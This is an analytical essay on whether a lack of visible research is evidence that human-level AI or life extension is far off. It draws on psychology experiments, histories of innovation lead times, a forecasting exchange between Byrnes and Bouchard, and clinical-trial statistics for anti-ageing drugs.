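In their main experiment, 325 British adults read eight short dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about the effects of tax reforms. The politician was either the finance minister or a junior member, and was asked either in Parliament, where lying was illegal, or by a journalist in the street. The question was either whether the reforms had made the country richer or whether they had worsened its debt. People took silence as a sign of the worse outcome, that the reforms had not made the country richer or that they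 had worsened its debt. They drew stronger conclusions when the politician was the minister and when the question was asked in Parliament. A separate group of 49 people estimated how biased, well informed and constrained such politicians would be. With those estimates, the model accounted for 98% of the variation in the main group's average answers.

The other experiment fitted the model less well. Its 185 participants read about Keith, who said nothing when someone asked whether his colleague Carl had committed misconduct. When Keith was Carl's friend, the participants' judgements matched the model's predictions. When Keith was Carl's enemy, they thought Carl less likely to be guilty, as predicted. But in that case they gave Keith's silence more weight at a party than at an official enquiry, and more if he rarely saw Carl at work, both the reverse of the prediction. Young and colleagues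 suspect that people expected loyalty between colleagues to keep Keith quiet, but adding loyalty to the model did not reproduce the results. The 98% figure also comes from only eight averages, and the second experiment lost nearly half its data to a programming error. The experiments are better evidence that people consider motives than that the model describes how they do it.

People also weigh a source's motives when the source speaks. *Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication* (2025) found that American participants in two experiments discounted advice from selfish speakers who would gain by misleading them.

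A university researcher who gains by publishing would like people to believe that a new method works, but a false claim could ruin their career. If the researcher has published nothing, they probably have no working method. Silence is weaker evidence when a company gains by waiting, because publishing would help its competitors whether or not its work is going well. For example, say the researcher and the company each have a 20% chance of having a working method. If they had one, the chance of publishing it within two years would be 90% for the researcher and 20% for the company. After two years without a publication, the chance of having a working method would be about 2% for the researcher but still 17% for the company.

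Most companies have mixed motives. A company that is raising money wants investors to know that it has succeeded but doesn't want competitors to know how, so it may show a result and withhold the method. For such a company, the lack of a demonstration is therefore better evidence of failure than the lack of a paper. Young and colleagues also note that a source may have an overriding reason for silence, such as a court case, and would add this to the model as another variable. Wartime censorship and a company's publication rules are similar reasons.

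The politician and Keith both ignored a direct question, whereas a laboratory that has published nothing may never have been asked one. Outsiders learn more from an executive's refusal to tell a parliamentary committee whether a project works than from a laboratory's lack of publications.

### Closed circles

Goldberg's conditions can also fail because reports don't reach the person. Someone in what philosophers call an epistemic bubble, a social circle that leaves out relevant information, may follow the news closely and still miss whole subjects. Goldberg gives the example of a devoted Fox News viewer who dismisses reliable reports on climate change because he hasn't seen them on Fox.

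The inference can then keep people in the bubble. In *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure* (2021), Hundleby connects Goldberg's work with Douglas Walton's research on how people may treat a question as settled once they have argued it through. On her account, relying on coverage is an extreme case, because people can settle the question with almost no argument and justifiably dismiss surprising claims. This saves a lot of time, since nobody can investigate every supposed cure for ageing. But someone in a bubble may use the same inference to reject a report that would have shown them how poor their coverage was.

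Levy points out that people can't detect this just by examining their own reasoning. Someone may think "If that were right, I would have heard" whether they are dismissing a bad objection to good science or a good objection to bad science. A person who follows only sceptics may also miss advances in AI, while one who follows only enthusiasts may conclude that there are no serious obstacles because nobody has mentioned any. A partial check is to pick twenty important results from five years ago out of a recent review of the field and count how many one had heard of at the time. Someone who had heard of only two shouldn't infer much from having heard nothing lately.

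The inference failed for the aeroplane. In 1905 the Wright brothers made flights of up to 38 kilometres near Dayton, Ohio. In January 1906, Scientific American's *The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance* doubted that the flights had happened, because "the enterprising American reporter" would have found out and published the story long before. The argument seems to meet Goldberg's conditions. America had plenty of newspapers, the public was interested in flight, and more than three months had passed since the first disputed flight.

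The press did not cover the Wright brothers' flights reliably. Reporters had come to see a flight in May 1904, but the weather prevented one, and most had lost interest by the time the machine left the ground four days later, according to the Library of America (2019). In *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown*, Fred Kelly, the brothers' authorized biographer, writes that passengers on a passing tram line saw the flights and went to the Dayton *Daily News* to ask why it hadn't reported them. "We just didn't believe it," its former city editor told Kelly. Kelly suggests that the lack of coverage in turn led people who saw the machine from passing trains to doubt their own eyes, because they thought the newspapers would surely have mentioned a flying machine.

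The brothers' secrecy may have contributed. Kelly denies that they were secretive, but East Carolina University says they avoided the press and photographers in 1904 and 1905 to protect their method of control. Amos Root, a beekeeper who watched them fly, wrote in his magazine *Gleanings in Bee Culture* that he had been "under a promise of secrecy" (Root, 1905) during the summer of 1904. But secrecy can't explain why editors turned away eyewitnesses, or why *Scientific American* did nothing with the account that Kelly says Root sent it.

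The magazine later sent eleven questions to the seventeen people the Wrights had named as witnesses, which it could have done at the start. In April 1906 it summarized their answers in *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances*.

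## How long before arrival does research become visible?

Newspapers near Dayton missed an aeroplane that was already flying, but human-level AI and life extension don't exist yet. Even someone who missed no news could hear only about research that has begun to produce something worth reporting. The argument from silence therefore depends on how many years before arrival research reaches that point, and people who use the argument usually assume that the number is large.

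### From an idea to a changed economy

Brooks thinks forecasters go wrong because they confuse four processes that run at very different speeds.

| Process | How long it takes | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a new idea into a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | Neural networks |
| Generating hype | Months | AI agents, absent from San Francisco's bus advertisements in mid-2025 and on most of them a year later |
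| Deploying a finished product at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | The Linux operating system, begun in 1991 and adopted by Microsoft in 2012 |
| Reshaping the economy | Over 50 years of use at scale | Electricity in homes |

People who forecast AGI or life extension mostly mean the first machine or treatment that works, so only the research stage has to come before arrival. If a technology instead "arrives" only when it has changed how most people live, outsiders will see it spreading for decades beforehand, and seeing no sign of it today would count heavily even against a forty-year forecast. Brooks's figures may overstate how long AI takes to deploy, though, since chatbots have spread much faster than Linux did.

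His history of neural networks shows how long the research stage can last. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published the first computational models of neurons in 1943. By 1960 researchers had settled on a version that resembles the units in today's networks. They needed many more years to work out how to train large networks and make them recognize an object anywhere in a picture. Twenty years after that, in 2012, a deep network from Geoffrey Hinton's group beat older methods of labelling images. Large language models followed about a decade later.

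Brooks describes this as sixty years of research, which fits a start in 1960. Counting from 1943, it is nearly eighty. The papers were never hard to find, but an outsider in 1975 or 1995 could not have found good evidence that neural networks would ever do anything remarkable, and people declared the approach dead several times. Someone searching for any research at all would have found it decades too early to be useful, and would not have found research that was clearly working until quite late.

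### Tracing innovations back to their sources

Several groups have tried to measure the delay between research and its use by working backwards from finished technologies. The US Department of Defense began one of the largest attempts, Project Hindsight, in the mid-1960s to learn whether its research money was well spent. Teams of specialists examined twenty weapon systems, including missiles, a transport aircraft and naval mines. They looked for science and technology that the previous generation of weapons had not used, and traced it back to "events", each a new idea and the work that first tested it.

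Project HINDSIGHT documented 710 research and development events that contributed to weapons. Its final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), found that basic research on an assigned problem was used in a weapon's development about nine years after someone conceived the research. Some basic research without such a target took twenty years or more. In an earlier *Science* article, *Project Hindsight*, two of the project's leaders, Sherwin and Isenson, compared new weapons with ones in use ten to twenty years before. Only 10% of the innovations that improved the newer weapons already existed when engineers designed the older ones.

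The method was likely to find short delays. The teams looked only for what the older weapon lacked, and they mostly went back no further than 1945, although they accepted some scientific work from as early as 1935, so they could not have found a fifty-year delay.

The National Science Foundation, which funds a great deal of basic research, sponsored a study called TRACES that had no such limit. The IIT Research Institute traced the origins of five civilian innovations: the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, the contraceptive pill, the magnetic ceramics used in early computer memories, and a technique for trapping molecules in frozen gas. The history of the magnetic ceramics went back to work on crystals in 1895. The investigators found that all five innovations originated in research done with no application in mind. They also counted how much of the research was complete at various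 times before each innovation.

| Years before the innovation | Share complete: research with no application in view | Share complete: research aimed at an application |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 22% |
| 20 | 70% | 38% |
| 10 | 85% | 62% |

If we interpolate between the table's rows, half of the untargeted research was complete about 25 years before the innovation, and half of the targeted research about 15 years before. Each team decided for itself how to classify the work, so the gap between the columns is less certain than it looks from the percentages. The sponsors' interests may also have influenced the findings, since the Department of Defense's study made targeted research look efficient while the Science Foundation's made basic research look indispensable.

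In *Ben Franklin and Open Heart Surgery*, the medical researchers Comroe and Dripps (1974) complained that everyone in this dispute had chosen their own examples. They instead asked physicians and surgeons to name the most important advances in heart and lung medicine since 1945, and took the top ten. With consultants, they identified about 150 bodies of knowledge that those advances had required and some 3,000 scientific reports behind them, and they planned to analyse 500 of the reports in detail. They had no results yet, but their account of open-heart surgery, which headed almost every list, shows how much a lead time depends on where one starts counting.

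Open-heart surgery requires a machine that pumps and oxygenates the patient's blood while the heart is still. The surgeon John Gibbon began working on one in 1934, the year a pure form of heparin, a drug that stops blood from clotting, became available. He needed about fifteen years of research and a few more of engineering. But the machine also required plastics, which chemists began to synthesize in 1905, and surgeons needed the electrocardiogram, whose history Comroe and Dripps trace to Benjamin Franklin's work on lightning in 1752. The lead time of open-heart surgery is therefore a little under twenty years, about fifty years or two centuries, depending on whether we count from Gibbon's first work on the machine, the first synthesis of plastics or Franklin's work on lightning.

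Long lead times can also include long periods with little research. *A Page in the story of hypertension* (Comroe, 1978), a lecture, describes how the clergyman Stephen Hales measured the blood pressure of horses in the 1720s, using a brass tube, a goose's windpipe and a nine-foot glass pipe. Hales was mainly curious about how sap rises in plants. Little more happened for a century, and someone who searched in 1780 would have found one old book and no active research. In 1828, a medical student called Poiseuille replaced the glass pipe with a small mercury gauge. Scipione Riva-Rocci introduced his arm cuff for patients in 1896, about 175 years after Hales's experiment.

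Riva-Rocci apologized in print for learning of a similar instrument only after finishing his own, and blamed his "unfortunate habit of not keeping up with the literature". Since even an inventor can miss his closest competitor's work, an outsider can certainly miss the work of both.

### What the histories say about the premise

The histories mostly support the lead-time premise's claim that research begins long before a technology arrives. Weapons, medical machines and electronic devices all drew on work that was at least a decade old, even if the final steps were quick.

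The evidence gives less support to the claim about scale, at least for the early years. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering put the median cost of an event at about $45,000 for technology and $60,000 for science. Taking a typical event from its first demonstration to the point where engineers could use it cost about another fifteen times that amount. Most of the spending therefore came after researchers had shown that the idea worked, and anyone watching budgets would have noticed little before then.

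Even specialists who saw the early work often misjudged it, so seeing it did not give them a reliable warning. The Hindsight investigators examined a sample of important contributions from outside the circle of recognized experts. Colleagues knew what the researchers were trying to do but disagreed sharply about whether it was any good. The researchers who turned out to be right had left the group and found money elsewhere.

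Hindsight is also relevant to Aaronson's version of the argument, which is about missing answers rather than missing researchers. About 60% of the events that contributed to the Minuteman II missile happened after engineers began developing it. For the Lance missile, the figure was 41%. In Lance's case and at least two others, planners had been told that all the necessary knowledge already existed, but the traces showed that it did not. A project can therefore be a few years from success with much of its research still to be done. But the engineers on Minuteman II already had Minuteman I, so they knew that such a missile was possible. Nobody has a working example of life extension or of an artificial mind equal to a person's, and the unanswered questions there may be much more fundamental.

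All these investigators started from successes, which limits their findings here more than their choice of starting dates does. We can now trace the heart-lung machine back through heparin to Gibbon's laboratory, but a doctor in 1934 could not have picked out that line of research from the projects that came to nothing. The studies measure how long the research took, but not for how many of those years an outsider could have told that it was going to work.

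### The last obscure paper

This distinction came up in an October 2025 online exchange between Bouchard and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. Bouchard put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%, arguing in part that language models would never become AGI and that something new would have to replace them. Even if someone discovered the right approach soon, Bouchard thought it extremely unlikely to go from conception to a working AGI in seven years. Byrnes agreed about language models but thought Bouchard was far too confident about how long a new approach would take.

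Byrnes asked Bouchard to imagine hearing a forecast in 2018 that an approach with only a paper or two to its name would, within seven years, have about 40,000 papers and hundreds of billions of dollars behind it. It would also produce systems that passed doctoral qualifying exams and solved new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This forecast would have sounded absurd in 2018, but it describes what happened with language models. Byrnes added that the next approach would start with more computing power and better software than researchers had in 2018. Another participant questioned how much of this would transfer, since engineers had built much of it for today's methods.

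Bouchard was not persuaded. Language models had made great progress in seven years without becoming AGI, and most people who expected them to become AGI thought it would take another two to seven years, for a total of nine to fourteen. If language models were never going to become AGI, their progress showed only that a lot can happen in seven years, which Bouchard had never denied. Bouchard then gave some examples of slower progress.

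| From | To | Years | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early language models of the current type, 2018 | Language models of 2025 | 7 | Byrnes |
| Backpropagation, a method of training neural networks, 1970 | AlexNet, the image-labelling network from Hinton's group, 2012 | 42 | Bouchard |
| First models of neurons, 1943 | Victory of the program AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol, 2016 | 73 | Bouchard |
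| AI scientist Yann LeCun's research plan, 2022 | Human-level AI, by LeCun's own estimate in 2024 | At least 12 | Bouchard |

Bouchard regarded LeCun's figure as a goal rather than a forecast, and admitted that perhaps none of the comparisons was apt. The comparisons do have different endpoints, since AlexNet was the first striking success of a long effort, while the 2025 models came several years after language models had begun to impress people.

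Byrnes then conceded that a line of research takes much more than seven years to get from its *first* obscure paper to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But he denied that it takes that long from the *last* obscure paper, after which the results are so impressive that everyone pays attention. The first paper on the right approach might already be ten years old, and still unknown because the approach hadn't yet produced anything remarkable. If Bouchard was waiting for a new kind of system that used language and solved problems that existing models couldn't, Byrnes guessed that its appearance would leave only zero to two years before superintelligence.

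None of Bouchard's comparisons refutes that guess. The approach looked unpromising during the 42 years between backpropagation and AlexNet, so that gap shows how long obscurity can last rather than how long success takes to follow it. Byrnes's own comparison doesn't support the guess either, because language models were already impressive by about 2020, and in 2025 people in both camps could still agree that AGI had not arrived. His figure rests on his wider views about AI, including his belief that a human brain needs much less computing power than today's language models.

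Byrnes and Bouchard disagreed less than it first appeared. Byrnes said he wouldn't have objected if Bouchard had given a new approach less than a 20% chance of reaching AGI in seven years, instead of less than 0.1%. Bouchard replied that the 0.1% was for AGI by any route, and that "extremely unlikely" had no number attached. Both also assumed that language models will not lead to AGI. If that assumption is wrong, the successful approach has been visible to outsiders for years.

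### The visible phase

The period that Byrnes had in mind is the visible phase, the last part of the lead time, in which outsiders can see that an approach is working. Call its length V. If the technology will arrive in t years, the visible phase has already begun if V is at least t, and has not begun if V is shorter. Someone who looks carefully today will therefore find nothing with a probability of roughly

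P(silence, given arrival in t years) ≈ P(V < t)

The formula is only approximate because a searcher can overlook visible work. It no longer includes the lead time. Whether an approach takes ten years to develop or eighty, if outsiders can recognize its promise only in the last three, seeing no promising work now is not evidence against its arrival in four years.

Nobody has measured V for a representative set of technologies, so any figures have to be illustrative. A convenient choice is the exponential distribution, which needs only a mean, m:

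P(V < t) = 1 − e^(−t/m)

The table gives the probability of silence today for three means.

| Mean visible phase | Arrival in 5 years | Arrival in 20 years | Arrival in 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.92 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 10 years | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 30 years | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.74 |

If research becomes visible an average of ten years before arrival, a lack of visible research would be somewhat surprising for a technology five years away and entirely normal for one twenty or forty years away, so it does little to distinguish twenty years from forty. To see the effect on a timeline, suppose someone starts with the probabilities in the second column below, then searches and finds nothing.

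| Arrival | Before the search | After silence, mean of 10 years | After silence, mean of 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| In about 5 years | 20% | 9% | 5% |
| In about 20 years | 30% | 31% | 23% |
| In about 40 years | 20% | 24% | 24% |
| Much later or never | 30% | 36% | 48% |

If visible phases average ten years, a lack of visible research halves the chance of arrival in five years but slightly raises the chance of arrival in twenty, because some of the probability lost from the early date shifts to the later one. If they average two years, as someone close to Byrnes's view might think, no figure in the second column changes by much more than one percentage point. A lack of visible research begins to support the conclusion that the technology is more than two decades off only if visible phases average thirty years, and even then there is a 23% chance of arrival in about twenty years.

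The same thing happens within a single forecast. Suppose someone gives the technology a 20% chance of arriving in the next twenty years, spread evenly at 5% for each five-year period. If research is visible for an average of ten years before arrival, finding none lowers the total to about 12%. The chance for the first five years falls from 5% to about 1%, while the chance for the last five falls only to 4.5%. Finding no visible research is therefore good evidence that the technology won't arrive within five years, but not good evidence that it won't arrive within twenty.

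A version of this result doesn't depend on the exponential distribution. Before the probabilities are rescaled to total 100%, silence cuts the weight on arrival dates closer than the median length of the visible phase by at least half, and the weight on later dates by less than half. A sceptic who thinks silence counts that heavily against arrival in twenty years must therefore believe that at least half of all visible phases last twenty years or more.

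The visible phase can't be longer than the lead time, so the histories at least set some upper limits. Hindsight's targeted basic research took about nine years from conception to use, and Gibbon's machine took a little under twenty. Nobody could have seen either working on the first day, so their visible phases were shorter than that. The aeroplane's was shorter still. Byrnes mentions that Wilbur Wright once thought powered flight was fifty years away and achieved it two years later, so even the inventor had little warning, and readers of *Scientific American* had none.

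Neural networks may be an example of a longer visible phase. If they eventually lead to human-level AI, and the visible phase began with their success in 2012, it has lasted fourteen years so far. A mean of around ten years seems easier to defend than one of thirty, but there are few examples and they weren't chosen at random.

The length of the visible phase also depends on who is looking and what they count as a sign. When LeCun published his plan in 2022, Byrnes took it seriously enough to write a detailed response about its safety. Someone who waits for a working system may not react to the same research for another ten years. If the plan succeeds, Byrnes will have had much more warning than that person, but he will also have had more false alarms, since most research plans fail. An argument from a lack of visible research needs a sign that appears early enough to be useful but not so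 often that it means little.

### What the exponential form gets wrong

An exponential distribution makes very short visible phases the most common. That may be right for a discovery that one experiment can settle, but most technologies need some minimum time between the first convincing result and a working product. If every visible phase lasted at least eight years, a lack of visible research would rule out arrival in the next eight years. An exponential distribution with a mean of ten years would still give a 55% chance of seeing no research now if arrival were eight years away, so it would badly understate the evidence against early arrival.

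The formula is also memoryless, meaning that once an approach has become visible, the expected wait stays the same however long people have been watching. A technology that has looked promising for twenty years would be no closer, on average, than one that started to look promising last week. That is sometimes accurate, but it is clearly wrong for a project that is passing one test after another.

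A single mean can hide uncertainty about the kind of technology involved. Suppose visible phases for AI are equally likely to average two years or eighteen. The overall mean is still ten years, but if arrival is five years away, the probability of seeing no visible research now rises from 0.39 to 0.58. If arrival is twenty years away, the probability hardly changes, from 0.86 to 0.84. Someone who can't decide between Byrnes's picture and a slower one should therefore treat the absence of visible research as weaker evidence against AI arriving soon than the ten-year mean suggests.

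The calculation also assumes that V is unrelated to when the technology arrives. If research speeds up, visible phases may get shorter, and histories of weapons from the 1950s will then make the current lack of visible research look more informative than it is. Secrecy would also shorten visible phases. Regulation can lengthen them, since a drug against ageing has to go through years of clinical trials before doctors can prescribe it. The visible phase for life extension should therefore have a minimum length that better laboratory work can't reduce.

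## Life extension, where testing itself takes years

A lack of visible research is stronger evidence that life extension is far off than that human-level AI is, because a company can rarely test a drug on people quickly or in private. An AI company can find out within weeks whether a new model works, whereas a drug company tests a treatment on animals first and then on people in three phases. Phase I mainly checks safety in a small group, Phase II looks for signs of benefit, and Phase III compares the treatment with a placebo or an existing drug in a large group. Companies list most of these trials in public registers, so outsiders can usually learn about a treatment years before it becomes available.

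Clinical development took a median of 10 years in 2025, according to *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) by IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers. The median was 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024, according to an IQVIA executive's article in Applied Clinical Trials, *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Part of that time is spent waiting to enroll patients, which took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9, and part is spent waiting between trials. The gaps between trials grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Better management could shorten both waits, and half of drugs take less time than the median, so ten years is typical, not a minimum. With laboratory and animal work included, the average is more than 13 years, according to *Need for NAMs* by Filipova, Boomgaarden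 and colleagues (2026).

Most drugs also fail. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* reports that between 2014 and 2023, 47% of drugs passed Phase I, 28% of the rest passed Phase II, 55% of those passed Phase III, and regulators approved 92% of what remained. A drug entering Phase I therefore had a 6.7% chance of approval. Filipova and colleagues found that 80–91% of drugs entering trials have failed since the 1960s. Some of them work for groups that oppose animal testing, and they use the failures to argue against it, but their failure rates come from other people's published data and roughly agree with Norstella's. If each has a 6.7% chance, ten unrelated drugs in Phase I give an even chance that at least one reaches patients. A single promising trial is therefore weak evidence that a treatment is coming, but if there are no trials at all, that is strong evidence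 that none will arrive within a few years.

### How many people, and for how long

These figures are for ordinary drugs, which have to treat a disease. A drug that lengthens life has to delay death, and a trial can't show that it does until its participants have aged.

Suppose 10% of the people in a trial would die within five years, and a drug cuts that to 9%. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it isn't. The number of people they need in each arm, meaning each of the two groups they compare, is about

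n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With 0.10 and 0.09, n is about 13,500. The trial needs 27,000 people for five years to detect a drug that saves one person in a hundred.

A treatment that adds decades to life should have a much bigger effect, but how soon it appears depends on how the treatment works. The table assumes that a person's risk of death doubles every eight years, which is roughly right for adults.

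| Treatment | Years of follow-up | Deaths without it | Deaths with it | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts deaths by a tenth | 5 | 10% | 9% | 13,500 |
| Slows ageing by a fifth | 5 | 10% | 9.6% | 75,000 |
| Slows ageing by a fifth | 15 | 40.5% | 35.9% | 1,750 |
| Makes the body ten years younger at once | 5 | 10% | 4.3% | 320 |

After five years on a drug that slows ageing by a fifth, patients are biologically only one year younger than they would have been, and few deaths have been avoided. Researchers would need an enormous trial or a very long one to detect the effect. Real rejuvenation would be much easier to detect, requiring only a few hundred patients to show it within five years. Drugs that slow ageing should therefore give outsiders more warning than treatments that reverse it.

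### Shortcuts

A trial can be smaller if it uses a composite endpoint, which counts the first of several events, such as heart disease, cancer, dementia or death. If half of the untreated group would have at least one of these during the trial, and the drug cuts that share to 45%, the trial needs about 1,560 people in each arm. But a drug could delay some of these diseases without lengthening anyone's life.

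A biomarker, a measurable sign of how fast someone is ageing, would save more time. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* (Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller, 2026) describes a test of one in mice. Researchers trained a machine-learning model on blood samples from untreated mice and from mice on four of five regimes known to lengthen life, then used it to predict whether mice on the fifth would live longer. For males, it predicted longer lives whichever regime was left out. If something similar worked in people, researchers could compare several drugs in a one-year study and choose the best for a longer trial.

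But the model also predicted longer lives for females on two drugs that lengthen life only in males. Austad and colleagues take this to mean that the females share some of the chemistry of slow ageing. This is a reason for caution about replacing a lifespan trial with a blood test, because the test would have passed two drugs that don't make females live longer.

Human markers have a related problem. In a trial of rentosertib, a drug for a lung disease, six "clocks" that estimate age from blood proteins gave younger readings. Garth cautions in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* (2026) that researchers still have to separate slower ageing from successful treatment of the disease. Fully validating a marker requires showing that people whose readings improve go on to live longer. A validated marker could therefore save decades of testing for later drugs, but for the first one,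 markers would mostly help researchers decide what to test.

### What outsiders can see in 2026

The best evidence comes from mice. The Interventions Testing Program, which the US National Institute on Aging funds, gives candidate drugs to genetically varied mice at three sites and publishes every result, including failures. Outsiders can therefore be fairly sure that a drug missing from its list of successes either failed or never entered the programme. *Dynamics of genetic and somatic trade-offs in ageing and mortality* counts 62 drugs tested, about a quarter of which had some benefit. Results can vary with the details of the test. *Extension of lifespan by epicatechin, halofuginone and mitoglitazone* reports that mitoglitazone, a diabetes drug candidate, lengthened the lives of male mice, but Fight Aging!'s *The Interventions Testing Program Shows that Another Eleven Compounds Do Not Slow*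 lists it among the failures in a later batch.

Austad and colleagues list 14 drugs or combinations that lengthened life in mice, nine of them only in males. Rapamycin had the largest effect of any single drug, lengthening median life by 23% in males and 26% in females, and it worked even when mice started it in late middle age. Rapamycin with acarbose, a diabetes drug, added 29% in males. These results are some sign of life extension, since a gain of 25% would add about twenty years if it carried over to people.

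Two groups spent the three decades from 1987 to 2017 testing whether eating less slows ageing in rhesus monkeys. They reached conflicting conclusions, probably because their diets and methods differed. A trial of rapamycin in pet dogs is under way and can detect a 9% change in lifespan. Nearly all human trials aimed at ageing have been small studies of safety or exploratory measures, and Austad and colleagues say that no treatment has yet been proven to slow human ageing.

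The best-known attempt to go further has not started. The American Federation for Aging Research's *The TAME Trial* describes a plan to give metformin, a diabetes drug, or a placebo to 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 at 14 sites for six years, with a composite endpoint. *A TAME Attempt to Slow Aging Part 5* reports that by 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had accepted the design and the organizers had much of the money. The trial would cost about $50 million, and its organizers are still raising funds. Metformin is off patent and costs little more than aspirin, so no company would profit from a good result. The trial's absence is therefore better evidence about who pays for research than about whether metformin works. The mouse programme does give reason to doubt metformin, since it could not reproduce earlier reports that the drug lengthened life.

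Companies have put far more money into "reprogramming", which uses genes to return old cells to a younger state. Shinya Yamanaka shared a Nobel Prize in 2012 for using four genes to turn adult cells back into something like embryonic ones. Doing that inside a person could cause tumours, so the Boston company Life Biosciences uses three of the genes, leaving out the one most associated with cancer, and tries to take cells only part of the way back. In January 2026 Life Biosciences (2026) announced that the FDA had cleared its treatment, ER-100, for the first human trial of partial reprogramming.

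Doctors inject ER-100, a gene therapy, into one eye of people with optic nerve damage, who then take an antibiotic for eight weeks to switch the genes on. In October 2026 the company reported that the treatment appeared safe in its first three patients and that two of them showed early signs of better vision, according to Park (2026), in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*. A safety board then allowed triple the dose for the next group, as 红星新闻's *全球首个细胞“返老还童”人体试验取得阶段性成功* (2026) reports. Three patients are far too few to show that the treatment works, and better vision in one eye would not show that it extends life.

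The trial shows how much of this research is public. Veeva's *Evaluating ER-100 for Safety in People With Glaucoma* lists the dosing plan and the 28-day wait after the first patient at each new dose. News can lag a little. National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) describes an injection in April, but Life Biosciences announced its first dose on June 9.

Altos Labs has much more money and has shown less. Altos Labs' *About* gives its mission as reversing disease and injury through "cell rejuvenation". The blog Live in the Future reports that the company raised $3 billion in 2022 and has no treatment in human trials. That is sixty times what TAME needs, though Altos may not have spent it all. Anyone who argued in 2010 that life extension was distant because nobody was investing in it would have to drop that argument now, but a sceptic can still point to the lack of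 late-stage trials.

### Ten, twenty and forty years

If a treatment is going to be *proven* by 2036 to add decades to life, it should already be in human trials designed to measure ageing or death rather than eyesight. Suppose someone had put the chance of such proof by 2036 at 10%. If the proof were coming, outsiders would have perhaps a 90% chance of finding a suitable trial today. If it weren't, they might have a 5% chance. Finding no such trial then lowers the probability of proof by 2036 from 10% to about 1%.

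The same search is much weaker evidence about arrival between 2036 and 2046. Going by development times for ordinary drugs, a company could start laboratory work in 2033 and still finish by 2046. If a treatment arriving in that period has only a 30% chance of showing up in a suitable trial now, finding no such trial lowers a 10% estimate of arrival to about 8%. Mouse experiments are a better sign on this timescale, because a treatment that will transform human lifespans by 2046 should probably be producing very long-lived mice by the early 2030s. So far, no drug in the testing programme has extended mouse lifespan by more than 29%.

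Even the lack of very long-lived mice today is weak evidence against life extension by 2066, because work on the successful approach may not start until the 2040s. People who think life extension is unlikely within forty years need another reason, such as the belief that ageing has too many separate causes for medicine to treat.

### Escape velocity and drugs that already exist

The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, who popularized the idea of longevity escape velocity, would say that this requirement is too strict. In his view, a 60-year-old with twenty years left could take a treatment that adds ten and use the extra time to wait for a better one, so no single treatment has to add fifty years. If treatments improve quickly enough, the person never runs out of time, even though none of the treatments is a complete cure.

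Long trials would delay the first treatments without slowing the rate at which later ones arrive. If a better treatment enters trials every year and each trial takes ten years, then after the first decade a better treatment comes out every year. Long trials alone therefore don't rule out escape velocity. But any treatment that comes out before 2036 must be in trials now or soon, so this argument doesn't support forecasts of escape velocity in the next few years.

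Life expectancy is also rising far too slowly to reach escape velocity, which requires a gain of at least one year per year. According to Austad and colleagues, American life expectancy rose by 1.9 years in the first 19 years of this century, although death rates from heart disease and cancer fell by 37% and 27%. That is a gain of a tenth of a year per year. Treating diseases separately seems unlikely to close this tenfold gap, which is why advocates want to treat ageing itself.

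A better objection to the argument from missing trials is that a drug that slows ageing may already be in pharmacies. Doctors can legally prescribe an approved drug for a purpose that regulators never approved, and Austad and colleagues report growing demand for rapamycin. If rapamycin slows ageing in people as it does in mice, some patients are already benefiting, though nobody will be able to prove it for many years.

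A drug already in use is more likely to have a modest unnoticed effect on lifespan than a large one. Doctors have prescribed metformin for diabetes for more than sixty years, and if it added decades to life they would almost certainly have noticed. They could easily have missed an extra year or two, because people with diabetes differ from other people in many ways. Healthy people started taking low doses of rapamycin much more recently, so the lack of very old users is not yet evidence against a large effect.

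### Stealth research

Outsiders may also be unaware of research that companies keep private. The medical researcher John Ioannidis wrote about "stealth research" in 2015, after the blood-testing company Theranos had become famous without publishing its science. *Metabolic profiling* summarizes his complaint that stealth research leaves people unable to tell which evidence to trust amid possible breakthroughs, aggressive announcements and media hype.

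Start-ups have little financial reason to publish their research. *Voice is the New Blood*, a study of companies that try to diagnose illness from people's voices, reports earlier research which found that publishing made no difference to a company's valuation. *Assessing the Clinical Robustness of Digital Health Startups* counts more than 1,900 digital health start-ups in the United States that had each raised over $2 million, for a total of $77 billion since 2011. It also notes that earlier studies found no robust clinical evidence for many of their products. A lack of papers from a well-funded longevity company is therefore weak evidence that it has found nothing.

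A company's secrecy isn't evidence that it has found something, either. Theranos was hiding a technology that didn't work. Some companies want independent scientists to confirm their good results, and *Metabolic profiling* reports that many firms that measure chemicals in blood have made publishing part of their business strategy.

Secrecy also gets harder as a drug approaches the market. Altos Labs could have remarkable results in mice that nobody outside the company has heard of, but it couldn't sell a treatment in the United States without first testing it on people and showing the results to regulators. A company could hide the early years of a project, which would shorten the warning that outsiders get, but it could hardly hide a treatment two years from approval.

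### What AI could speed up

AI may shorten the search for drugs. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that 75% of AI-enabled drugs from small companies passed Phase I over the latest three years, a much higher rate than for comparable drugs developed without AI. In Phase II they did no better, and the sample was small. If AI raised the Phase I rate in Norstella's figures from 47% to 75% and changed nothing else, a new drug's chance of approval would rise from 6.7% to 10.6%. That would be a large gain for the industry, but each successful drug would take as long as before.

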